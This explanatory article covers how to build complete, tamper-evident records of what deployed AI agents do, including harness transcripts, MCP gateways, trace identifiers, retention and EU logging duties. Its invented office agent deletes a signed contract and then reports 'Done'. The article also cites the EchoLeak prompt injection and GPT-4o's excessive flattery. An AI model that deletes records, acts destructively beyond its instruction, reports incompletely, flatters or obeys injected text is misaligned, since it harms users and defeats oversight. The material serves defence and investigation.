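# Reliable records of what deployed AI agents did

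## What a record of an AI agent's actions is and who can write it

A record of an AI agent's actions is a stored account of what the agent did, which a computer system writes while the agent works or soon afterwards. People need one when something has gone wrong and nobody watched it happen, such as when a customer gets a message that no employee sent or a contract disappears from a shared drive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. To find out what happened, an investigator has to read logs. The software that runs the agent, the computer it runs on and the services the agent called may each have kept logs. These differ in what they cover and who controls them, so investigators have to know which system wrote the log they are reading.

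### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. A program called the harness gives the model its inputs, carries out the actions specified in its output, and returns the results. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the logging policy as part of the harness, along with the rules for retrying and stopping. So the fullest record of an agent's actions usually depends on a setting in the same program that runs the agent.

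Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, carries out an instruction. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, query a service or change something. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model sends a final message, and one instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps each tool call and its result as separate items with a shared identifier, so a reader can match them.

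A transcript is the harness's step-by-step record of the model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Engineers also call it a "trace" or "trajectory", and Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists the three terms as synonyms.

Many agents work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes such an environment as starting from a prepared workspace and changing step by step as the agent uses its tools. After the task, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and is answerable for it) may reset the container to an earlier or empty state, which discards any changes made since. The isolation is seldom complete. In Codex, Bolin explains, the restrictions on files and network apply only to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that reach the agent through the Model Context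 Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents list and call outside tools, must enforce their own limits.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A small company runs an office agent in a container on an employee's laptop. The employee tells it to tidy one customer's folder, which is in the company's cloud storage. The container holds a working copy that synchronises with that folder. The agent lists the folder, opens four documents, and deletes one that looks like a duplicate but is a signed contract. It then uses an outside mail tool to tell a colleague in another office that the folder is in order, and reports "Done". It has made seven tool calls, two of which changed something.

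### Request, execution, effect and report

People who ask "what did the agent do?" may mean the model's request, the harness's execution of it, the effect on the world, or the agent's report afterwards. In the example, the request is text containing a delete command, the execution is the harness running that command in the container, the effect is that the contract is gone from the cloud storage, and the report is the word "Done". When all four agree, as they ordinarily do, treating them as the same thing does no harm. The distinction matters in an investigation, which usually starts when they may disagree.

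A tool call that an agent requests may never be executed. In the experiments of *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate between the model and its tools refused any call that contradicted the current state of the task. In one set of runs, it refused 63 calls over 29 turns of conversation, 62 of them because the step was already done, and in 22 of those turns the agent tried again. The gate returned each refusal to the model as the result of the call. A count of the requests in those transcripts would therefore include 63 calls that were never executed.

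Calls can also get lost without any deliberate refusal. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that the harness may never dispatch a requested command, or may return only part of a program's output to the model. Its remedy is a monitor inside the harness that records selected internal function calls with their arguments, return values and errors, producing a harness trace alongside the agent's trajectory. The trace was designed to help improve the harness, but it is also useful to an investigator, because a transcript of what the model received will not show a warning that the harness left out of the output.

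An action's effect can also differ from what the transcript suggests for more ordinary reasons. If the agent had written and run a short script, the transcript would contain one command, with the deletion somewhere inside it. If the synchronisation failed, the contract would be missing from the container but safe in the cloud. The mail tool may return "sent" as soon as it has handed the message over, even if delivery later fails. Anthropic illustrates the distinction with a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Ezell and colleagues likewise ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance), separately from the log of inputs and outputs. They give an example where the log alone would be insufficient,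 because snapshots of a browser may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in a previous session.

In Codex, the agent's report is the message to the user that ends the loop on every turn, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model writes this message as it writes everything else, and no step in the loop that Bolin describes compares it with the files. The message is therefore weak evidence even if agents rarely report unfinished work as finished. The later section on weighing such accounts covers how often they do. In the example, "Done" is arguably true because the employee has the tidy folder she asked for, but she does not learn from it that a contract is missing.

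### The traces of one small job

The job with the customer folder could leave traces in six places if someone has switched logging on. The gateway in the table is a program between the agent and a model, tool or network that forwards each request and can record it. In this example, it is between the agent and the mail tool.

| Where the trace is | What it can contain | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
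| The agent (the text the model currently has before it) | The instruction, seven requests, the results that came back, "Done" | Output the harness did not pass on; early steps, once a summary has replaced them |
| The harness | The same steps with times, and errors or refusals if it logs them | What a script did inside a single command; the final state of the cloud folder or the colleague's inbox |
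| The gateway | The call to the mail tool, with recipient and text, and the tool's answer | The deletion and the reading of documents, which took place in the container; delivery of the email |
| The laptop | Programs that ran, the file's removal from the working copy, network connections | The employee's instruction; what the cloud storage did with the change |
| The cloud storage platform | The deletion, its time, the account behind it | Whether the employee or the agent acted, if both use her account; the email |
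| The colleague's mail server | The message, its time of arrival, the computer that delivered it | Anything the agent did before the email; whether a person or a program wrote it |

The agent's own trace is the least durable record. When a conversation in Codex grows past a set length, the harness replaces the model's input with a shorter list of items representing the earlier conversation, including an encrypted item that the operator can't read. The model's reasoning also comes as a readable summary alongside an encrypted block. Unless the harness has saved the full version elsewhere, the early steps of a long job remain only in condensed form, and an agent that answers questions about them the next day is working from that condensed form.

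Email has had a rule about traces for decades. The internet standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.2.8 DATA Command* requires every receiving server to put a "Received" line at the top of a message and forbids mail programs from changing the lines that earlier servers added. The line can include the name and network address of the sending computer. For the office agent, that address would normally belong to the company behind the mail tool, so the line would lead an investigator to that company but not to the laptop.

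Only the agent's context and the harness record both the deletion and the email, but they are part of the system under investigation. The cloud storage and the colleague's mail server are independent of that system, but each records only one of the seven events. Most of the practical work in setting up records comes from this tradeoff between coverage and independence.

### The 2024 proposal

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures for overseeing agents: activity logs, identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, and real-time monitoring. Software for building agents already logged some of their actions. The proposed logs would record certain inputs and outputs, in more detail where the stakes were higher, so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. They recommended more study before anyone adopted the measures, largely because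 a detailed log of someone's agent is close to a log of what that person does.

They also recognised the trade-off shown in the table. A deployer, their term for whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users, can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider knows only what concerns its own service. They wanted both to keep logs. A deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and a tool provider's log may be more useful for understanding the effects of the tool itself.

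Some agents have no deployer in this sense, because users download a model and run it themselves. For these agents, Chan and colleagues looked to the companies whose services the agents still need. Tool providers could refuse agents that lack an identifier or similar safeguards, and could go on logging requests as before. Compute providers could detect very large deployments and ask the customer for proof that such measures are in place. The paper mentions compute providers' logs only in a passage on privacy risks, which suggests that custody of them might be decentralised. It concedes that tool providers' logs can fail to identify agents, because an agent can use a website through its ordinary pages, as a person would, and then looks like a human visitor in the log.

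### Four properties of a good record

The value of these records depends on four properties. A record is complete to the extent that it contains the actions that occurred. It is accurate if each entry matched the facts when the system wrote it. It is unaltered if nobody has changed, removed or inserted entries since then. It is retrievable if the person who needs it can find it, get access to it and read it in time to use it.

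Records managers work with a similar list. According to the Digital Curation Centre's summary, the international standard ISO 15489 lists authenticity, reliability, usability and integrity. The later edition, published as Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), keeps the same four. The standard does not list completeness separately, but a list for agent records should, because every entry in a log can be correct even when the action that caused the damage is missing.

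The gateway in the example illustrates this. Suppose the company protects the gateway's log so well that nobody could change an entry unnoticed. The log is accurate, unaltered and easy to retrieve, but it contains only one of the seven tool calls. Completeness also depends on what one counts, and the log contains one of the two actions that changed something. Neither figure helps the employee, because the missing change is the one involving the contract.

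The transcript has the opposite problem. It contains all seven calls, and we can assume each entry was correct. But if the harness saves it as a file in the container, where the agent can delete files, a later reader can't rule out that something has edited it. This can happen without bad intent, since an agent told to tidy up may delete a log as clutter.

The definition of accuracy includes the words "when written" because the facts can change later. If the employee restores the contract from the recycle bin the next morning, the cloud storage's entry about the deletion is still accurate. The entry also correctly names her account, and it becomes misleading only when someone takes the account name as proof that she deleted the file herself.

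An otherwise excellent record can still be impossible to retrieve, most often because it has expired or the person who needs it lacks access rights. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. Suppose the customer asks for the contract six weeks after the agent visited the folder. The AI provider's copy of the exchange has expired, and the company reset the container on the evening of the visit. The colleague's office has an email saying the folder is in order. The cloud storage still has its record of the deletion, but the employee who gave the instruction needs an administrator to open it.

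## Deciding what the record must be able to show

An operator has to choose what its logs will contain before anything goes wrong, because nobody can add missing details months later. It also can't rely on an alarm to switch on fuller logging in time. The company in the example hears about its contract from a customer, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

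The easiest way to decide what to record is to start with the questions an investigator will ask. For the deleted contract, she will want to know which agent and model version deleted it, on whose authority, what the agent had read by then, exactly what it did, and what resulted.

### From questions to fields

An agent can keep the same name but behave differently after someone changes its model, harness or system prompt (the standing instructions that come with every task), so the entry needs a version for each. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact model version, because investigators need it to rerun the incident and to group it with others from the same system. They also want developers to keep a log of changes between versions. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could not at first tell which change was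 responsible. It suspected several that had each looked beneficial alone.

Authority has two parts: the person who gave the instruction, and the credential (a login or access token) that made another system accept the action. In the example, the instruction and the credential are both the employee's. Ezell and colleagues ask operators to record whether the agent got its access from the user, from the developer, or by creating its own account. If someone had to approve the action, the record should include the approval too.

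What the agent had read matters because identical actions can have different causes. The agent may have deleted the contract because two files looked alike, or because one of the documents contained a hidden instruction to delete the other. A list of actions would look the same in both cases. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real vulnerability of this kind, EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what could happen but not why Copilot followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find out why.

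The entry needs to record which tool the agent called, the exact arguments and whether the harness executed the call. It also needs two fields for the result, one for the tool's reply and one for a separate check of what changed.

### A sample entry

The table contains a complete entry for the deletion, the sixth of the agent's seven tool calls. The harness would store it as one line of structured text. All the values are invented.

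| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Job 0412, step 6 | Places the deletion after the reading and before the email; a gap in the numbers points to a missing entry |
| Written by | Harness on laptop 14 | Identifies the system that made the record, and so who could have altered it |
| Start and end | 5 October 2026, 16:42:07.310 to 16:42:07.655 UTC | Lets an investigator match the entry with the cloud storage's log |
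| Agent | office-agent-3, harness version 4.2.1 | Separates this agent from others and from its own earlier versions |
| Model | example-model-2026-08-14 | Gives the exact model version, for comparison or a rerun |
| Settings | settings-0093 | Points to a saved copy of the system prompt, tool list and permissions |
| Instructed by | Employee 117, first message of the job | Names the person whose request started the work |
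| Credential | Employee 117's cloud account, through the synchronisation program | Explains why the cloud storage's log names her |
| Approval | None; the settings allow deletion in this folder | Distinguishes a permitted action from one that bypassed a check |
| Read beforehand | Steps 1 to 5: folder list and four documents, with version numbers | Shows what the agent had to go on |
| Tool and arguments | Command tool: delete "Customers/Hartwell/contract (2).pdf" | Gives the exact request |
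| Target before the action | 412 KB, cloud version 3, hash 7c41… | Identifies the file's content, whatever its name |
| Status | Executed | Other values: refused, failed, timed out, unknown |
| Tool's reply | Exit code 0, no output | Gives the result that the harness returned to the model |
| Check afterwards | Gone from the working copy at 16:42:08; cloud copy not checked | Separates the tool's reply from the effect |
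| Full content | Store B, item 0412-06, key 2026-10 | Points to the complete text, which the operator keeps elsewhere |
| Keep until | Entry: 5 October 2027; full content: 3 January 2027 | Sets the retention period for each part |
| Hash of previous entry | e90b… | Ties the entry to step 5, so that a later change becomes detectable |

"Cloud copy not checked" is a useful value because a reader could not tell from an empty field whether the harness had checked. The harness has to describe the target before the deletion, so it must pause to read the file first. It can do that for a plain delete command, but if the agent had deleted the file from inside a script, the harness could not have identified the target in advance and the fields describing it would be empty.

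If the harness receives the model's reasoning, the full content can include it. That reasoning may explain why the agent treated the contract as a duplicate. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match what led to its actions, so an investigator should use it as a lead to check.

### Matching records to possible causes

The proposal in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* goes beyond single entries because it is meant to explain incidents and prevent new ones. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors (how developers trained and set up the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (observable failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting). Any of these could have caused the contract to go missing. The system prompt may have told the agent to remove duplicates without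 asking. The employee's word "tidy" may have been too vague. Or the agent may have opened both files and overlooked the signature.

Each explanation needs different evidence, so they ask operators to store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including filters and other programs around the model. Operators would also store timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. For tools, they want records of attempted and completed actions, any instructions the agent had for using the tool, and errors with their causes. An incident report would include only part of this, with personal details removed. The operator would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request.

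When a customer has a zero-retention agreement, the AI provider stores none of their exchanges by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation of an incident may then be impossible. They suggest strict eligibility rules for these agreements, which could reduce certain incidents such as misuse but would do little for an honest company whose agent deletes the wrong file. Such a company can still keep its own log, because the agreement covers the provider's copy and the harness can save the same inputs and outputs on the customer's side. But it can't expect the provider to fill any gaps in that log.

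### Proposed formats

In guidance on agents, the general aim is auditability, meaning that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. Under this guidance, the agent's developer builds the logging, the organisation that deploys the agent adapts the logging to its own use, and the user gets a way to inspect what the agent did on her behalf. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent. The record should cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information as well as tool calls, but the principle does not specify which fields to log.

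*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that each event in the log have an identifier, a time, the system and actor involved, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form section for details, and hashes that link it to neighbouring events. The paper's main addition is to record human decisions in the same log as technical events. When a manager approves a deployment or waives a control, an entry records the manager's reasons, the scope and any conditions.

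Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers have to establish which version was live, what its settings were and who approved it, and in many organisations that information is scattered over configuration files and email threads. The format suits this sort of question but is less helpful for the deleted contract, because it has no fields for the tool, the file or the result, which would have to go into the free section. They also note that a log gives the order of events without showing that one caused another.

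*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is closer to the sample entry. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard, and this version expired on 29 September 2026. It specifies eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. An action can be a tool call, a tool response, a decision, a delegation to another agent, an escalation to a human, an error or a change in the agent's running state.

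Two of the investigator's questions are hard to answer from a log in Sharif's format. The model's identifier is optional, and no field names the person who gave the instruction. The log mentions a human only if they overrode the agent or received an escalation. The result may also be missing. In the sample log for a £500 transfer, a payment call is marked "success" and the session then closes, with no entry for the payment service's response.

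Sharif differs most from the sample entry in forbidding raw inputs and outputs in the log. An operator who needs them must store them in a separate system with its own access controls. A tool's arguments appear only as a hash, so the entry for the contract would contain the command tool's name but not the delete command or the file's name.

### Full content, metadata or a hash

A hash is a short value that a program computes from content. The same content always gives the same hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct different content that has the same hash. Metadata here means everything in the entry except the text of documents and messages. An operator can combine the options, but what the investigator of the contract can establish from one option alone depends on which it is.

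| What the log keeps | What it can establish later | Storage for 10,000 entries a day | What a reader of the log learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | What the deleted document contained and what else the agent had read | About 1 GB, if the content averages 100 KB per entry | The customer's documents and the employee's messages |
| Metadata only | That the agent deleted a file of this name at this time | 10 to 20 MB | File names, recipients and working hours |
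| Metadata and a hash | The same, and whether a copy found later is identical to the deleted file | About the same | The same, plus any hashed content that is easy to guess |

The 10 to 20 MB figure is Sharif's estimate and comes to 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year before compression. The 100 KB figure is an assumption, and agents that work with screenshots would need far more. Storing even full content is cheap at these sizes, so for most text-based agents privacy will be a bigger concern than storage.

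A hash is useful only to someone who already has a copy of the content, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. If the colleague in the other office finds an old copy of the contract, the hash can confirm that it matches the deleted file byte for byte. But the same contract saved again with a new date inside the file has a different hash.

Hashes protect privacy less well than they appear to, because anyone who can guess the content can hash the guess and compare. In the draft's sample log, for example, the arguments of a £500 payment appear as a hash beginning d4735e3a265e16ee. Hashing the digit 2 with the same function (SHA-256) gives a value that begins the same way. Sharif presumably used placeholders, but yes-or-no answers hashed in a real log would be just as easy to work out. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

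A mixture makes sense for most operators. They can keep metadata and hashes for a long time and the full content for a shorter time in a separate store, with a pointer between them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the shared log holds hashes and redacted summaries and points to more detailed logs with stricter access controls.

### The privacy objection

Privacy was already the main reservation in the 2024 proposal. In the example, a detailed log would hold the employee's instructions, the customer's documents and the colleague's address, and perhaps none of these people expected anyone to keep that information. Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting such logs become an excuse for surveillance of workers or users. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised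 or aggregated data. A store of everything an agent has read is also an attractive target for thieves.

Access control is the usual safeguard. Only a few people can open the full content, and the system records each time they do. This works against curious colleagues and gives some protection against intruders, but it protects staff much less from an employer who controls the access list and wants to watch them.

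For stronger protection, the operator can encrypt the full content and give the key to someone other than the log's administrators, such as a data protection officer or a staff representative. Reading an employee's messages then takes two people, and the key holder can insist on a reason. Destroying the key also makes every copy of the content unreadable, including those in backups. The risk is that someone loses the key before investigators need it.

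Ezell and colleagues instead recommend that operators keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. This works only if somebody notices the incident within that period. For the contract, which nobody misses for six weeks, 30 days would be too short and the 90 days in the sample entry would be enough. So the default should depend on how long a mistake can stay unnoticed. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. The company could also vary the period within a job, keeping the content of deletions and outgoing messages longer than that of documents the agent only read.

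Someone may also ask the operator to erase her data, as EU data protection law allows in some circumstances. Sharif's draft would have the operator destroy the entry's content and leave a marker with the original time, the type of action and the reason for the deletion. An investigator could still see that the agent acted at that time.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies customer folders would ordinarily fall into neither group, so the company in the example wouldn't have to meet these duties but could use them as a benchmark.

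Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no retention period.

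Two other articles set out the duty to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and Article 26(6) to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif's draft wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, and recommends twelve months for high-risk systems.

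These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It entered into force on 27 July, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), a blog post from May, said the delay would leave the six-month minimum unchanged, but it appeared before the final text. The exact wording is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act.

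The European Union attributed the postponement partly to delays in the technical standards meant to help providers comply. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It was still a draft in 2025, so providers designing logs for the 2027 deadline should check whether the final version is out.

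## Recording at a gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway forwards the agent's requests to its tools. Because it is a separate program from the harness, the operator can run it outside the agent's container, where its log won't be removed by a container reset or by the agent cleaning up files. But a gateway records only what passes through it, so before relying on one, an operator has to work out which of the agent's actions go through it.

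### Three places for a gateway

A model gateway is between the harness and the AI provider. Every query to the model, including the results of earlier tool calls, passes through it, and so does every reply. Its log therefore contains most of the transcript. It covers every kind of action the model requests, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system, such as the delete command in the example). But the results in the log are only as accurate and complete as what the harness passed on. If a call fails and the harness retries it without querying the model, the log contains one request for two attempts. Anything the provider encrypts, such as the condensed history in Codex, is also unreadable in the log.

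A tool gateway sits between the harness and the MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through MCP. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026), which covers 2,297 code repositories, treats the gateway as one of three roles in the protocol, alongside the client that makes calls and the server that answers them. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) explains that logging belongs at the gateway because a server can reliably log the calls it receives but has no information about the other servers the same agent uses. A tool's vendor may not supply the gateway. The commercial file-transfer product in the paper's case study had no gateway controls for MCP and left them to the customer.

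A network gateway sits where traffic leaves the agent's container or the company's network. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an established version from cloud computing, the "sidecar", a proxy that intercepts all traffic between services and produces traces without changes to the application's code. A similar proxy around an agent would cover every program the agent starts, including programs that don't use MCP. However, it would usually record only the destination, the time and the amount of data.

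For the job with the customer folder, the three logs would contain the following.

| Gateway | Deletion of the contract | Email to the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The delete command, and the result the harness returned | The request with recipient and text, and the tool's reply |
| Tool | Nothing | The request, the permission check and the tool's reply |
| Network | A connection to the cloud storage, if the synchronisation traffic uses this exit | A connection to the mail tool's server |

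### One call through a tool gateway

The email is the seventh call of the job and the only one that uses MCP. The harness turns the model's output into a request that contains the method ("tools/call"), the tool's name, the arguments and a block of extra information labelled "_meta". Under the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, a request sent over the web can also carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, as an example in mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* shows, so a gateway can log both without reading the body. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), servers reject a request whose headers and body don't match, so a log entry based on the headers shows that a call was requested but not that it ran.

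The gateway next checks which agent is calling and whether it may use the tool. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), each agent has a signed token containing its role. The proxy leaves forbidden tools out of the list it gives the agent and checks the agent's permission again when a call arrives, in case the model invents a tool name or takes one from an injected instruction.

A gateway should also record the calls it refuses, in words that distinguish them from the calls it lets through. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an add-on for MCP that logs every decision about a server or tool as allow, deny or warn. In the more permissive of the product's two versions, a failed check produces a warning and the call goes ahead, so an investigator who took "warn" to mean "stopped" would wrongly conclude that the call never ran.

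If the check succeeds, the gateway writes its first entry and forwards the request. It then waits while the mail tool works, but it can't record what the tool does. AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, based on a talk by Alex Volkov and Benjamin Eckel, describes how this gap affects developers. Those used to following their own code from end to end can no longer tell whether a failure happened in the agent, in the call or inside the remote server.

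A tool's reply needs some interpretation. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finished normally, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the request before running anything, or the server crashed during the call. In a test with ten calls of each kind, the proxy logged all 40 and marked the ten rejected calls as not executed. It marks a crashed call as executed but unsuccessful, which is cautious because the server may have crashed before or after doing the work. If the call was meant to send an email, an investigator should treat that entry as "unknown" and check whether the recipient's mail server received the message.

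A simpler gateway can easily misrecord two kinds of reply. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that an MCP tool can report an error inside a reply that counts as successful at the protocol level. A gateway that logs only the status of the web request would record that error as a success. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that, under the July revision, a server can answer a call with a task handle, a reference to work still in progress. The gateway must then also log the later messages about that task, or its record will stop before the work is finished.

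When the reply arrives, the gateway writes a second entry and passes the reply to the harness. The two entries for the email might look like this, with all values invented.

| Field | Entry before forwarding | Entry after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 5518 | 5521 |
| Time on 5 October 2026 | 16:42:11.094 UTC | 16:42:11.612 UTC |
| Call | Job 0412, step 7 | Job 0412, step 7 |
| Caller | office-agent-3, for Employee 117 | Same |
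| Server and tool | mail.example, send_email, description hash 51b0… | Same |
| Arguments | Hash 88d2…, full text in Store B | See entry 5518 |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 14 | See entry 5518 |
| Outcome | Pending | Executed, no error |
| Reply | None yet | "Sent", message ID m-20931 |

Entries 5519 and 5520 belong to other agents that were using the gateway in that half-second. If the mail tool puts the same message ID in the email itself, an investigator can use it to find the exact message on the colleague's server. The entry includes the server's name and a hash of the tool's description because the tool's name alone doesn't identify what ran. Metere describes cases where two servers offered tools with the same name, and where a server changed a tool's definition after the agent had read it.

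### Joining the entries of several gateways

An investigator with three logs has to match the entries that belong to the same call. Matching them by time may work for one agent when traffic is light, but not for fifty agents that all use the same mail tool. The usual solution is for the harness to create an identifier at the start of a job and attach it to every request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard place for this identifier. In an example from one of its specification documents, the _meta block of a tool call contains a field named "traceparent" with the value 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01. The format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The long part after the first hyphen identifies the whole trace (here, the job) and stays the same in every request. The next part identifies the step that made the request. The final 01 means that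 the caller may have recorded this trace. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough for finding slow tools, but an audit log has to be complete, so the operator has to turn sampling off.

For the email, the joined record would look like this.

| Log | Time (UTC) | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | 16:42:10.958 | Trace 0af7…319c | The model requests send_email |
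| Tool gateway | 16:42:11.094 | Trace 0af7…319c, outgoing port 50122 | Call allowed and forwarded |
| Network gateway | 16:42:11.101 | Port 50122 | Connection to mail.example, 6 KB sent |
| Tool gateway | 16:42:11.612 | Trace 0af7…319c | Reply "sent" |

The network gateway's entry has no trace identifier because the identifier is inside the encrypted request. It also gives the tool gateway's address as the source, since the tool gateway opened the connection. An investigator can match the two logs by port number, provided the tool gateway records it. If the tool gateway keeps one connection open for many calls, a single network entry may cover all of them, and the investigator again has to compare times.

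A trace identifier is meaningless to people outside the engineering team, who usually search by customer or case. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used agents in its identity checks on customers. Its logs of MCP calls were adequate for debugging but lacked the case number under which the institution filed its decisions. An auditor looking into a rejected applicant could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the decision. After the institution required every tool call to include the case number, its internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case from that number alone. The equivalent for the office agent would be to record the customer's number next to job 0412.

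Operators who group calls by session have a more immediate problem. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and the header that carried the session identifier, according to the protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A logging package documented in June describes calls by method, tool and session (pkg.go.dev, 2026). After an upgrade, a log that depends on the session field may still receive every call but have no session identifier to group them by.

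*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough scheme, in which each call would carry identifiers for the session, the task, the call and the whole chain of calls, along with a summary of who had delegated authority to whom. The tool's reply would include a reference to the tool's own audit record, so the company could ask the mail provider for that particular entry. The paper illustrates the design with examples but does not measure a working system.

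All of these schemes depend on the harness to supply the identifier. If a faulty harness reuses an identifier, two jobs will appear as one in the log. The gateway should therefore also give each entry its own number and timestamp.

### Design choices

A gateway can write its entry before it forwards a call, after the reply, or both. Maxwell's proxy produces one signed receipt per call, which it can write only after the outcome is known because the receipt includes it. This keeps everything about a call in one place, but if the laptop loses power just after the mail tool accepts the message, the colleague has an email for which the gateway has no entry. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that instead writes a record after each decision to allow or refuse a call. The record holds the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the verdict, but no result, so a call that was allowed and then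 failed looks the same as one that worked.

Writing both entries solves these problems but makes the log longer. If a call has a first entry but no second, its outcome is unknown. Such calls cause the most trouble when the harness retries them, because the colleague may get the email twice. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes that the caller attach a key to every request that changes something, so that the tool can recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the gateway logs the key, an investigator can tell a retry from a second email that the agent meant to send.

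The operator also has to decide whether tool calls should go ahead when the log is unavailable, for instance because its disk is full. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, requires that a failure in the tracing code never make a tool call fail. This is sensible for performance monitoring, where a missing trace does little harm. In an audit log, however, a reader may mistake the gap for a period when the agent was idle, and the fault that stopped the log may well have disrupted the agent's work too.

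Stopping agents when the gateway can't write to the log avoids a gap in the record, but one full disk can then halt every agent in the company. A job may also stop halfway, with the contract deleted and the email unsent. Staff who lose an afternoon of work this way will want to switch the rule off. It is probably better to stop only the calls that change something and let the agent keep reading while the gateway holds the log entries in a local queue. A short "still running" entry every minute uses almost no resources and lets a reader distinguish an idle agent from a broken log.

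Local storage is fast and works without a connection, but in the example the log is on the employee's laptop and would be lost with it. If the proxy keeps its signing key in a file, any program running under the same user account could read the key, so Maxwell advises running the proxy under a separate account or in its own container when the machine has untrusted code. A central store survives the loss of a laptop and brings all agents' entries together, but it needs a working connection and collects a lot of private data in one place.

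Most operators will want the gateway to queue entries locally and send them to a central store every few seconds. The longer entries wait, the more of them a crash can destroy. *Governed MCP* holds up to about 30,000 records in a 4 MB memory buffer and moves the oldest to storage when the buffer is full. If an agent makes 500 calls a day, the buffer would take two months to fill, and a power cut on the last day could erase nearly two months of records.

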